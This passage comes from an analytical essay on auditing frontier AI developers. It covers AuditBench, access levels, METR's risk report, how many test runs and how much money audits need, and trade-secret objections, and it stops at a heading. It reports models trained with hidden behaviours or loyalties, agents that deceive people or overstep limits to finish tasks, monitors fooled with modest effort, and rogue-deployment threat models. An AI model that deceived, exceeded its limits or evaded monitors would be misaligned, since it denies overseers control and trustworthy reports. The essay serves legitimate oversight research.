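In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave the agent different tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, a second AI model wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue as raw text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%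 on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on those that the researchers had trained most effectively to hide their behaviour.

This result counts against the idea that white-box access always helps, but it is weaker evidence about what skilled people could do with that access, because the agent often neglected useful tools or followed false leads. The most successful "black-box" tools also made the model continue text in ways that an ordinary chat product doesn't allow, so auditors would still need special access to use them. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

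Other experiments with black-box methods have had mixed results. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that these methods can extract secrets from test models, but cautions that this may not hold for models that keep secrets better. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits largely missed a planted loyalty to a politician, while a check of the training data could flag it.

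Of the deeper kinds of access, these experiments best support fine-tuning, at least for claims about what a model can do. Probes and similar tools can give an auditor leads, but basing a verdict on them alone is still risky. For finding hidden objectives and loyalties, the training data may be as useful to an auditor as the weights.

### Three proposed levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* groups the options into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before. (They are separate from the four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which rank whole audits.)

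| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it opens | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | System prompt; broad topics in the training data; assertions about internal tests; details of the safeguards | Basic assurance and the discovery of obvious dangers | An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version |
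| AL2 | Fine-tuning; token probabilities; choice of sampling method; filter responses | How the company ran its tests; more detail on how it deploys the model | Better estimates of full ability, and targeted attacks on the safeguards | An evaluator could work out the model's size or parts of its design; ways around the safeguards could leak |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the auditor defines; direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data | Searches for hidden behaviour, and checks on the company's reported results | An evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model; competitors could copy training methods |

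The paper ties the levels to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the word. It treats AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as the state of the art, since companies had already given some outsiders access to fine-tuning or token probabilities. It describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. No outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model by January 2026, so AL3 was still a proposal.

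Some auditors have had less access than even AL1, which includes at least 20 business days for testing. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the paper. The paper bases its access levels on public information and discussions with experts, so they may not match what companies provide in private.

The levels fit capability testing better than compliance audits. Full internal reports and test transcripts appear only at AL3, alongside gradients, but an auditor checking whether a company ran the tests it promised needs the transcripts far more than the gradients. The paper says companies can mix levels, for example by combining AL1 model access with AL3 information. That combination would be more useful for many compliance questions, and it would avoid the risk that someone reconstructs the model from its activations.

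### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had something like that combination at four companies in early 2026. Its Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March and assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.

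METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means with benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They did much worse when a task required strategy, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

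To assess agents' motives, METR examined incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Models' opportunity to misbehave depended largely on whether the companies could catch misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. Raw chain of thought could show METR what a model wrote, but not whether it was also reasoning at length without writing it down. Information from the companies about model architecture helped METR assess this. According to METR, none of the companies' most capable models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it out. METR concluded that monitoring the reasoning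 was likely to work, though the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent some weeks inside Anthropic disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and current models would have to do such planning in writing.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In its progress report, METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR wrote that report for its supporters and had reason to present the work favourably,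 but the architecture information seems to have supported a conclusion that queries alone could not.

Some of the evidence still relied on the companies' own statements. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Querying the models could not confirm this, so an auditor would have to examine the training code and data. METR also gave weight to the absence of certain kinds of incident, though, as with an empty incident file, that does not prove none occurred. To confirm that a company had shared its most capable model, an auditor would need a reliable list of all the company's models.

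The terms of the pilot also limited what outsiders can learn from it. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could withdraw silently any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether any other company took part and then left. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

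The findings were also likely to go out of date quickly, because METR expected agents to become capable of much more robust rogue deployments within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

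## Compute, data and time to rerun tests

Computing power, data and time limit how many times an auditor can run a test, and therefore what it can conclude from the results. An auditor with a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune it will still learn very little if it has only three days and enough credit for fifty queries.

### Recomputing, rerunning and new tests

If a developer reports that its model completed a hacking exercise in 5 of 100 attempts, an auditor can recompute the figure from the developer's transcripts, rerun the developer's test, or write its own test.

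| | What the auditor needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Transcripts of every run, the scoring rules and the reasons for any exclusions; a few days and little computing power | Wrong arithmetic; inconsistent scoring; crashes or refusals counted as inability; dropped runs, if the transcripts are complete | A lucky or unlucky set of runs; a badly designed test; altered transcripts |
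| Rerun | Test code, prompts, tools, scoring rules, settings and the exact checkpoint; computing power for every run; days or weeks | A result that came from chance, the wrong checkpoint or unreported settings; invented transcripts | Flaws in the test itself, because the rerun repeats them |
| New test | Access to the model; its own tasks, tools and experts; usually the most time and computing power | Weak prompting; dangers the company didn't test for; a model trained to pass known tests | Misreporting of the company's own test, because a different test can honestly give a different score |

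Recomputing requires the fewest resources and is often the most useful option in a compliance audit, because it examines what the company did. If 40 of the 100 attempts ended because a software tool crashed, the model succeeded in 5 of the other 60, or about 8%. The auditor can discover this without running the model.

A rerun is harder to arrange months later, because the company must have kept the checkpoint, the test code and the versions of any tools the model used. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends that evaluators keep access to a model version after a newer one replaces it, partly so that developers cannot report only their best runs.

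Outsiders sometimes lack the resources to rerun a developer's tests. For this reason, OpenAI asked METR and others to review its fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss instead of repeating them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure or expertise for such work. OpenAI changed its procedure after the reviewers' feedback, but a review can't show whether repeating the experiment would give the same result.

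### How many runs an auditor needs

AI agents often perform differently when they repeat the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on the same 500 tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations, 60,000 runs in total. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The scores still varied when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. An auditor that reruns a test once and gets a score three points below the company's therefore has little reason for suspicion.

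Results also depend on the number of attempts per task. One of these agents solved an average of 34.4% of tasks with one attempt and 52.9% with five. If a framework covers attackers who can retry, a company that reports only single-attempt results understates the danger.

For rare failures, there is a simple rule. If a model fails at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

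p ≈ 3 / n

An auditor that sees 300 test runs without a failure can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. With 50 such runs, it can only say that the rate is probably below about 6%, and it would need about 3,000 to say that the rate is probably below 0.1%. The auditor can check the company's records the same way. If the company promises in its framework that the failure rate is below 1%, but ran the test only 50 times, its evidence doesn't support the claim, even if no run failed.

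The rule assumes that the runs resemble the situations the claim is about, so three hundred attempts at one task are weak evidence about other tasks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to choose the number of repeats. The tester runs 100 questions ten times each, then compares the variance in a single question's score between runs with the variance in average scores between questions. Once the run-to-run variance, divided by the number of repeats, is small compared with the variance between questions, further repeats add little, and an auditor with money left should spend it on new questions.

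Comparing two rates takes more runs. Suppose the company reports a 5% success rate on a dangerous task and the auditor suspects that the true rate is 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs on each side is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

A slightly more exact formula gives 435. Distinguishing 5% from 6% would take about 8,200 runs on each side.

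The number of runs the company did limits what an auditor can show by rerunning the test. If the company's 5% came from 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even if the auditor ran the test a million times and got 10%, it could not show that the company's figure was due to anything other than chance. It could, however, report that 100 attempts were too few.

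### What the runs cost

Sampling this many short answers from a small model costs little. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reports a cost of $1,465 for 1.8 million answers sampled from a small open model. At that rate, 300 answers would cost about 25 cents.

Agents cost far more to test because they work in many steps. At each step, the model usually processes the full record of the run so far and outputs its next action, which must finish before the next step can begin. If every step adds the same amount of text, the model processes about four times as much text in a 200-step run as in a 100-step run. Providers often charge less for text the model has already processed, which reduces the added cost. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, models averaged 262.5 calls and 94.3 minutes per task, at an estimated cost of $48.40.

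The table below therefore assumes $50 per run.

| What the auditor wants to establish | Runs | Cost at $50 per run |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below 1% (no failures seen) | 300 | $15,000 |
| The rate is 10%, not 5% | 870 (435 on each side) | $43,500 |
| The failure rate is below 0.1% (no failures seen) | 3,000 | $150,000 |

If the company has already done its 435 runs properly, the auditor pays only for its own half of the comparison, which costs $21,750. But a framework may cover several dangers and have more than one test for each.

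The assumed price could be badly wrong for any particular model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on long research tasks, gives average costs from $3.90 to $89.90 per task depending on the model, so 300 runs could cost between about $1,200 and $27,000. Auditors of frontier developers will usually face costs near the top of the range. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for the cheapest model to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These estimates use public list prices, and a developer running its own model presumably pays less.

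Such prices discourage researchers from repeating tests. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), which studied whether models can improve the software around them, estimates that evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes saving money by predicting from the first part of a run whether the agent will succeed, then stopping the run. This could help an auditor estimate an overall success rate, but it seems riskier for detecting rare misbehaviour, which might appear only near the end of a run.

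### Trading access for data and compute

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, so it would help to know when an auditor could make do with more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues studied this with simulated auditors. Their framework has five main steps:

1. Choose an audit task for which the researchers know the right answers, and a measure of success.
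2. Build a stand-in for the auditor. This is a small neural network, also called a probe, that takes in whatever the auditor can see and gives a verdict.
3. Vary three resources. Access starts with the model's output, then adds the probabilities or raw scores behind it, then the model's hidden layers (its intermediate calculations), beginning with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries or transcripts. Compute is the number of parameters in the probe.
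4. Train and score the probe at every combination of the three. Goyal and colleagues did this 64 times per combination, with different random seeds.
5. Connect the combinations that score equally well. If one has deep access and little data, and another has shallow access and plenty of data, the auditor can trade access for data.

For fairness, the probe had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates. This makes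 sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the internals add little.

**Manipulated answers.** In this test, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, and a probe was used to detect the swaps. The test covered 1,500 small classifiers and measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data or compute. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more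 than the prediction. Larger probes rarely helped.

The result depends on how cleverly the developer cheats. The researchers picked substitutes on which the model was about as confident as on the real input. When they tried a cruder substitution method, the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly.

The last task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a system prompt either asked the model to be truthful or told it to deceive the user about a simple statement, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

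More data partly made up for the missing layers, depending on the model. The table shows average AUROC for the largest probe.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
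| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, an auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did worse than an auditor with thirty times as many transcripts but without that layer. On Gemma the two did about equally well, and on Qwen the auditor with the layer did far better. An auditor facing a new model would not know in advance which of these results to expect.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, such as denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which the model picks a wrong answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question, it fell to about 0.5 on two models. For probes with access to hidden layers, more training data made these results slightly worse on average, and deeper access also made them worse for some lies. This may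 be because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the training examples. Larger probes raised AUROC by 0.03 on average. A real auditor rarely knows what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well the probes would work in an audit.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could negotiate over a bundle of access, data and compute. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* takes nearly the opposite view, that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, backdoors are very hard to find with queries even if the auditor has the full training data. But it also suggests that access to token probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because the answer depends on the claim being tested. More queries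 can probably replace deeper access when the claim is about how often a model does something visible, such as refusing dangerous requests, but they can't when the evidence isn't in the output at all.

The experiments also differ greatly from an audit of a frontier developer. The simulated auditors learned from labelled examples, including more than a thousand classifiers with known fairness gaps, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. The access ladder left out fine-tuning, training data and company documents. "Compute" meant the size of the auditor's probe, so the finding that compute mattered little for lie detection doesn't imply that an auditor can do without the $43,500 of agent runs. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their curves don't represent all audits, and offer the framework as a template for others.

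### How long evaluators get

Spending more on compute can shorten the machine time. At 94 minutes each, 300 agent runs would take almost 20 days one after another, but about a day if the company let the auditor run 20 at once. The human work takes longer, since someone has to build the test, fix it when it breaks and read the transcripts.

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the evaluation windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checking some of the entries by hand. A selection:

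| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with first access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
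| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o over about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, but OpenAI did not say how long any one tester had. Many companies disclose no duration, so the typical window could be longer or shorter than these periods.

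Evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

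Longer windows take up more of the company's staff time and may delay a release. A compliance audit can avoid most of this pressure because its findings are still useful months later. For example, an auditor can take until September to establish whether a company ran its promised tests in March, if the company has kept the evidence.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results of an assessment.

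This rules out the crudest conflict of interest, but an assessor that depends on the income may still worry about being hired again. Free use of the models creates a more technical problem, because the budget the company sets limits how strong the auditor's conclusion can be, perhaps without anyone intending it. If a company gives an auditor $5,000 of credit and each run costs $50, the auditor can do 100 runs. Even if the model passes all of them, the auditor can't conclude that its failure rate is below about 3%.

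Refusing the company's money protects an auditor's independence only if the auditor can pay for the runs another way, and few non-profits could afford to run frontier models for long. A more practical safeguard would be for the auditor and the company to agree, before testing starts, on how many runs the company will fund. *Phantom Gains* points out that a tester can estimate the cost from the number of questions, attempts and checkpoints, and the average length of an answer. The agreement should include a reserve for follow-up tests. Otherwise, an auditor that finds something alarming on its last funded run has to ask the company for the money to confirm it.

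## The trade-secret objection, premise by premise

A developer may agree to pay for an auditor's test runs but still refuse to show it the training code, on the grounds that the code is a trade secret. Developers seldom set out the full argument in one place, but it has four premises:

1. What an auditor needs to see includes trade secrets.
2. Showing them to an auditor puts the secrecy at risk, either because the law stops protecting them or because somebody leaks them.
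3. The company's loss would outweigh what the audit adds.
4. Less intrusive evidence would do.

There is a good case for each premise. A developer may spend billions of dollars finding out which training methods work, and some of the answers can be written in a few lines. A rival that learned them could skip the failed experiments. The people best qualified to audit a developer are machine-learning researchers, whom that rival would be glad to hire, and no court could undo what the rival learned. The public would get a short report that the company could perhaps have supported with a summary and a signed statement instead of giving auditors access.

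The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives a measured version of the developers' case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper supports outside assessment in "appropriate contexts" and accepts that assessors need documents, test results and sometimes controlled use of a model. But it says that companies should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect their training data and model weights, and that assessors should first show they can handle sensitive material. It adds that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a test exactly if it depends on the company's intellectual property or on systems the company cannot share securely. The paper describes what member companies do or have considered, and explicitly excludes assessments of regulatory compliance.

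In private, developers have been more worried about leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations of autumn 2026, who said AI companies feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals.

### How much of the evidence is secret

Much of the evidence in a compliance audit would be of little use to a competitor.

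| | Examples | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly not secret | Dates of tests, approvals, whether a test was run, how many runs staff excluded, who had permission to use a model | Checking whether the company followed its procedure |
| Hard cases | Training details that explain a misbehaviour, the prompts and tools that get the most out of a model, computing records | Judging whether the tests were good enough and whether the company's explanations hold up |
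| Plainly secret | Training methods, architecture, the mixture of training data, model weights | Looking for hidden behaviour, and checking technical claims that depend on how the company built the model |

In the invented commitment, a named officer must approve each model after seeing the test results. A rival gains nothing from learning that the officer signed on 12 March. A missing signature would embarrass the company but wouldn't help anyone build a better model. But even routine records can contain secrets. An approval date for an unreleased model can reveal the launch schedule, and computing records show how large the company's training runs are. The launch schedule loses its value once the model is out, which is another reason to do compliance audits after the release.

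The harder cases are those where the same fact can matter to both a rival and an auditor. When METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on its models' chain of thought, the full answer depended on what the training rewarded. METR needed that information to judge whether the models' written reasoning could be trusted, and a competitor would want it too. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

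Architecture raises the same problem, since METR relied on information about it in the Frontier Risk Report. Accounts differ on whether METR can see such information in its later work at Anthropic. CNA reported in October 2026 that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain "off limits" to METR's team. But an earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, said Anthropic could redact customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" from METR's publications. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, also describes them as grounds for redaction. If Anthropic can only redact these details, METR can still check a claim about architecture and publish its conclusion without the reasons, but if METR can't see them, it has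 to take Anthropic's word for the claim.

A company can regard something as a trade secret and still let an auditor see it. OpenAI says the assessors it signed up in November 2026 will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, checkpoints and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

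So the first premise is partly true. It gives a company a reason to protect particular documents, but it can't justify withholding the approval log.

### What the law protects, and what people remember

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can be a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, similarly requires that the information not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, that it have commercial value because it is secret, and that whoever controls it take reasonable steps to keep it secret.

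Both laws let a company share a secret in confidence, for example with staff or suppliers, without losing protection. Someone who receives a secret under a duty of confidence and then uses or discloses it without permission breaks the law, and the owner can ask a court for an injunction and damages. Protection ends when the owner tells people who have no such duty, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), or when the secret becomes public. A company therefore normally keeps its protection if it signs a confidentiality agreement with its auditor before sharing anything and limits who sees what.

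The auditor's habits matter too, because a company that handed secrets to a careless auditor might struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The levels are meant mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through METR's computer systems, but they also limit how much any one staff member could give away.

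A practical risk remains, because auditors change jobs and take what they know with them. Trade-secret law protects particular information but leaves people free to use their general skills, and the line between the two is unclear. Suppose an auditor watches a training method fail at one company and later joins another. If a new colleague proposes the same method, the former auditor may argue against it, perhaps without remembering why it seems like a bad idea. The first company would probably never find out, and would have trouble proving anything if it did.

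The law gives the company only limited help in preventing this. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, also refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements.

Companies and auditors can reduce the risk in other ways. One measure under discussion, according to Reuters, would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This addresses the risk directly and interferes fairly little with the audit, although qualified evaluators are scarce. Another would have company employees observe the evaluators. That seems worse for the audit, because staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague and the company would learn what the auditor was looking for. Brundage and colleagues suggest using "clean teams", a practice from company mergers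 in which a few people see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. In an audit, two members of the team might study the architecture, tell the others only whether the company's claim holds, and accept limits on their next assignments.

How much auditors add to the risk depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose that 500 employees know a training method and that each has a 0.1% chance of passing it to a rival in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

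1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

Adding six auditors, each five times as likely to leak as an employee, raises the chance of a leak to about 41%. If only ten employees know the method, the same six auditors raise the chance from about 1% to about 4%. The inputs are invented, but the comparison shows why the objection is strongest for a company's most closely held secrets and rather weak for things half the research staff already know.

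### Auditors and inspectors in other industries

Companies in other industries routinely show outsiders confidential information. Financial auditors read contracts, forecasts and board minutes, and the same few large firms audit competing companies. Bank examiners work full time inside the largest US banks, where they see loan files and internal risk models. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine how drug makers produce their medicines. Brundage and colleagues add potential acquirers, security testers and product-testing laboratories to the list.

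It is a crime for a federal employee to disclose a trade secret learned on the job unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The law on FDA inspections also forbids people to reveal or exploit a secret process they learn about through an inspection. It excludes financial data, prices and most sales data from inspection. Because Congress set these exclusions, a drug maker can't choose its own when an inspector arrives.

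Confidential supervisory documents still leak. In 2014, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who had moved to Goldman Sachs obtained some from a former colleague. The following year, Goldman paid New York's financial regulator a $50 million penalty. The case supports the developers' worry about people who change jobs, but the authorities punished those involved and kept sending examiners into banks.

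Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of resident bank inspectors, according to UA.News. The comparison has several weaknesses. METR's staff are private individuals, bound by their contracts and ordinary trade-secret law, which includes criminal penalties for theft, but not by the special duties of federal officials. They could also use what they learn more easily than bank inspectors could. An accountant who knows a manufacturer's profit margins can't make its products, but a machine-learning researcher might be able to try a new training method within weeks. Drug inspectors are a closer match because they see production processes, but drug makers often have patents to protect them, while AI developers seem to rely more on secrecy.

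Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points to a different weakness in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and a process refined over decades, while METR has six people at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says. Krell sells security services, and his complaint is about how much the team can cover, not about secrecy. A larger team could check more, but it would also give more people access to the company's secrets.

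Whether the loss outweighs the benefit also depends on whose losses and benefits count. If a training method leaks, the company bears most of the loss, but if an auditor finds that the company skipped a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, much of the benefit goes to people who have never dealt with the company. Even a company that honestly weighs its own losses and benefits will therefore tend to offer less access than would be best for everyone. This is a reason to let someone else decide the hard cases, though a regulator could make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to a company's secrets.

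The audit's price matters less because the estimated sums are small for a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at their first assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second perhaps $1 million or more.

The third premise is most convincing for model weights and the newest training methods, because a leak could be very damaging and few compliance questions depend on them. It doesn't seem to apply to test dates and approvals. In hard cases, the premise's strength depends on whether the auditor could reach the same conclusion with less access.

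### Summaries, attestations and reduced access

A summary protects trade secrets, but it also keeps auditors from seeing what its author left out or got wrong. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that company documents and reviews of test methods have such limits. It also reports that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find subtle but important problems, including mistakes in how the company originally ran them. If so, the industry's own experience is a reason to doubt that summaries of test results are enough.

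Brundage and colleagues propose having an AI system read material that is too sensitive to share and report its findings to the auditor. This could help if the auditor chooses the questions and can test the system on documents with known answers. The method isn't reliable enough to use alone. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the analysis agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

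Attestations are more useful for simple facts, such as whether the company has given the auditor a full list of its models. A false attestation could expose the company to legal action if customers or investors relied on it. Attestations also matter under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

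An attestation does not protect against an honest mistake. Anthropic would presumably have signed its first answer to METR about training pressure, which it revised only after METR asked for details. An auditor that accepts an attestation should therefore be free to ask how the company knows its claim is true and to check a sample of the underlying evidence.

Reduced access can work well for a narrow question. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" test of a small Gemini model. The evaluators were AVERI (the auditing institute where Brundage works) and Singapore's AI safety institute. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This access may be all an auditor needs to check a claim about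 how a model scores on a set of questions. It wouldn't help the auditor find out whether anyone had run the same questions months earlier, or who saw the results.

When the question is broader, reduced access can keep the auditor from noticing what it has missed. Apollo, for example, must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff OpenAI hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees are valuable because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

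OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", Mother Jones reports. It has also agreed not to hide data just because they are unfavourable, according to Infobae. But an unfavourable document can also contain real trade secrets, and an auditor that hasn't seen it can't tell why the company withheld it. A neutral expert could read the document and decide, and Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation for disputes over access.

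They also want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite two financial auditing standards. Those standards are somewhat milder, because a financial auditor that can't get enough evidence generally has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one, rather than assume the worst. The milder rule seems better for a first refusal, since the company may have a good reason. If the company keeps refusing and also rejects a neutral reader, the auditor has more reason to suspect that the document is damaging.

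The fourth premise therefore holds for only some claims. An auditor could reasonably start with the less sensitive evidence and ask for more when records conflict, an explanation depends on a secret, or a random check finds something missing from the summary.

### Users' privacy

Developers also have to protect other people's secrets. Records of incidents and misuse can contain users' medical questions, business plans or private messages, and many users would object to an outsider reading them. An auditor can answer most compliance questions, such as when the company tested a model, without reading customer conversations.

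Where user data do matter, the company can often provide results without the conversations themselves. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a 2026 pilot in which Anthropic did this with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations without receiving the raw transcripts, and the pilot released only aggregate findings. This protects users well and suits research on general patterns, but an auditor investigating one serious incident may need the actual exchange, with names and other identifying details removed. The pilot also excluded conversations from business customers and from software that uses Anthropic's API, so it couldn't reveal problems there.

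European data-protection law allows a company to show personal data to an auditor if it has a lawful basis and shares no more than the purpose requires. Privacy is therefore a good reason to limit which conversations an auditor reads, but not to withhold approval records.

### Legal privilege

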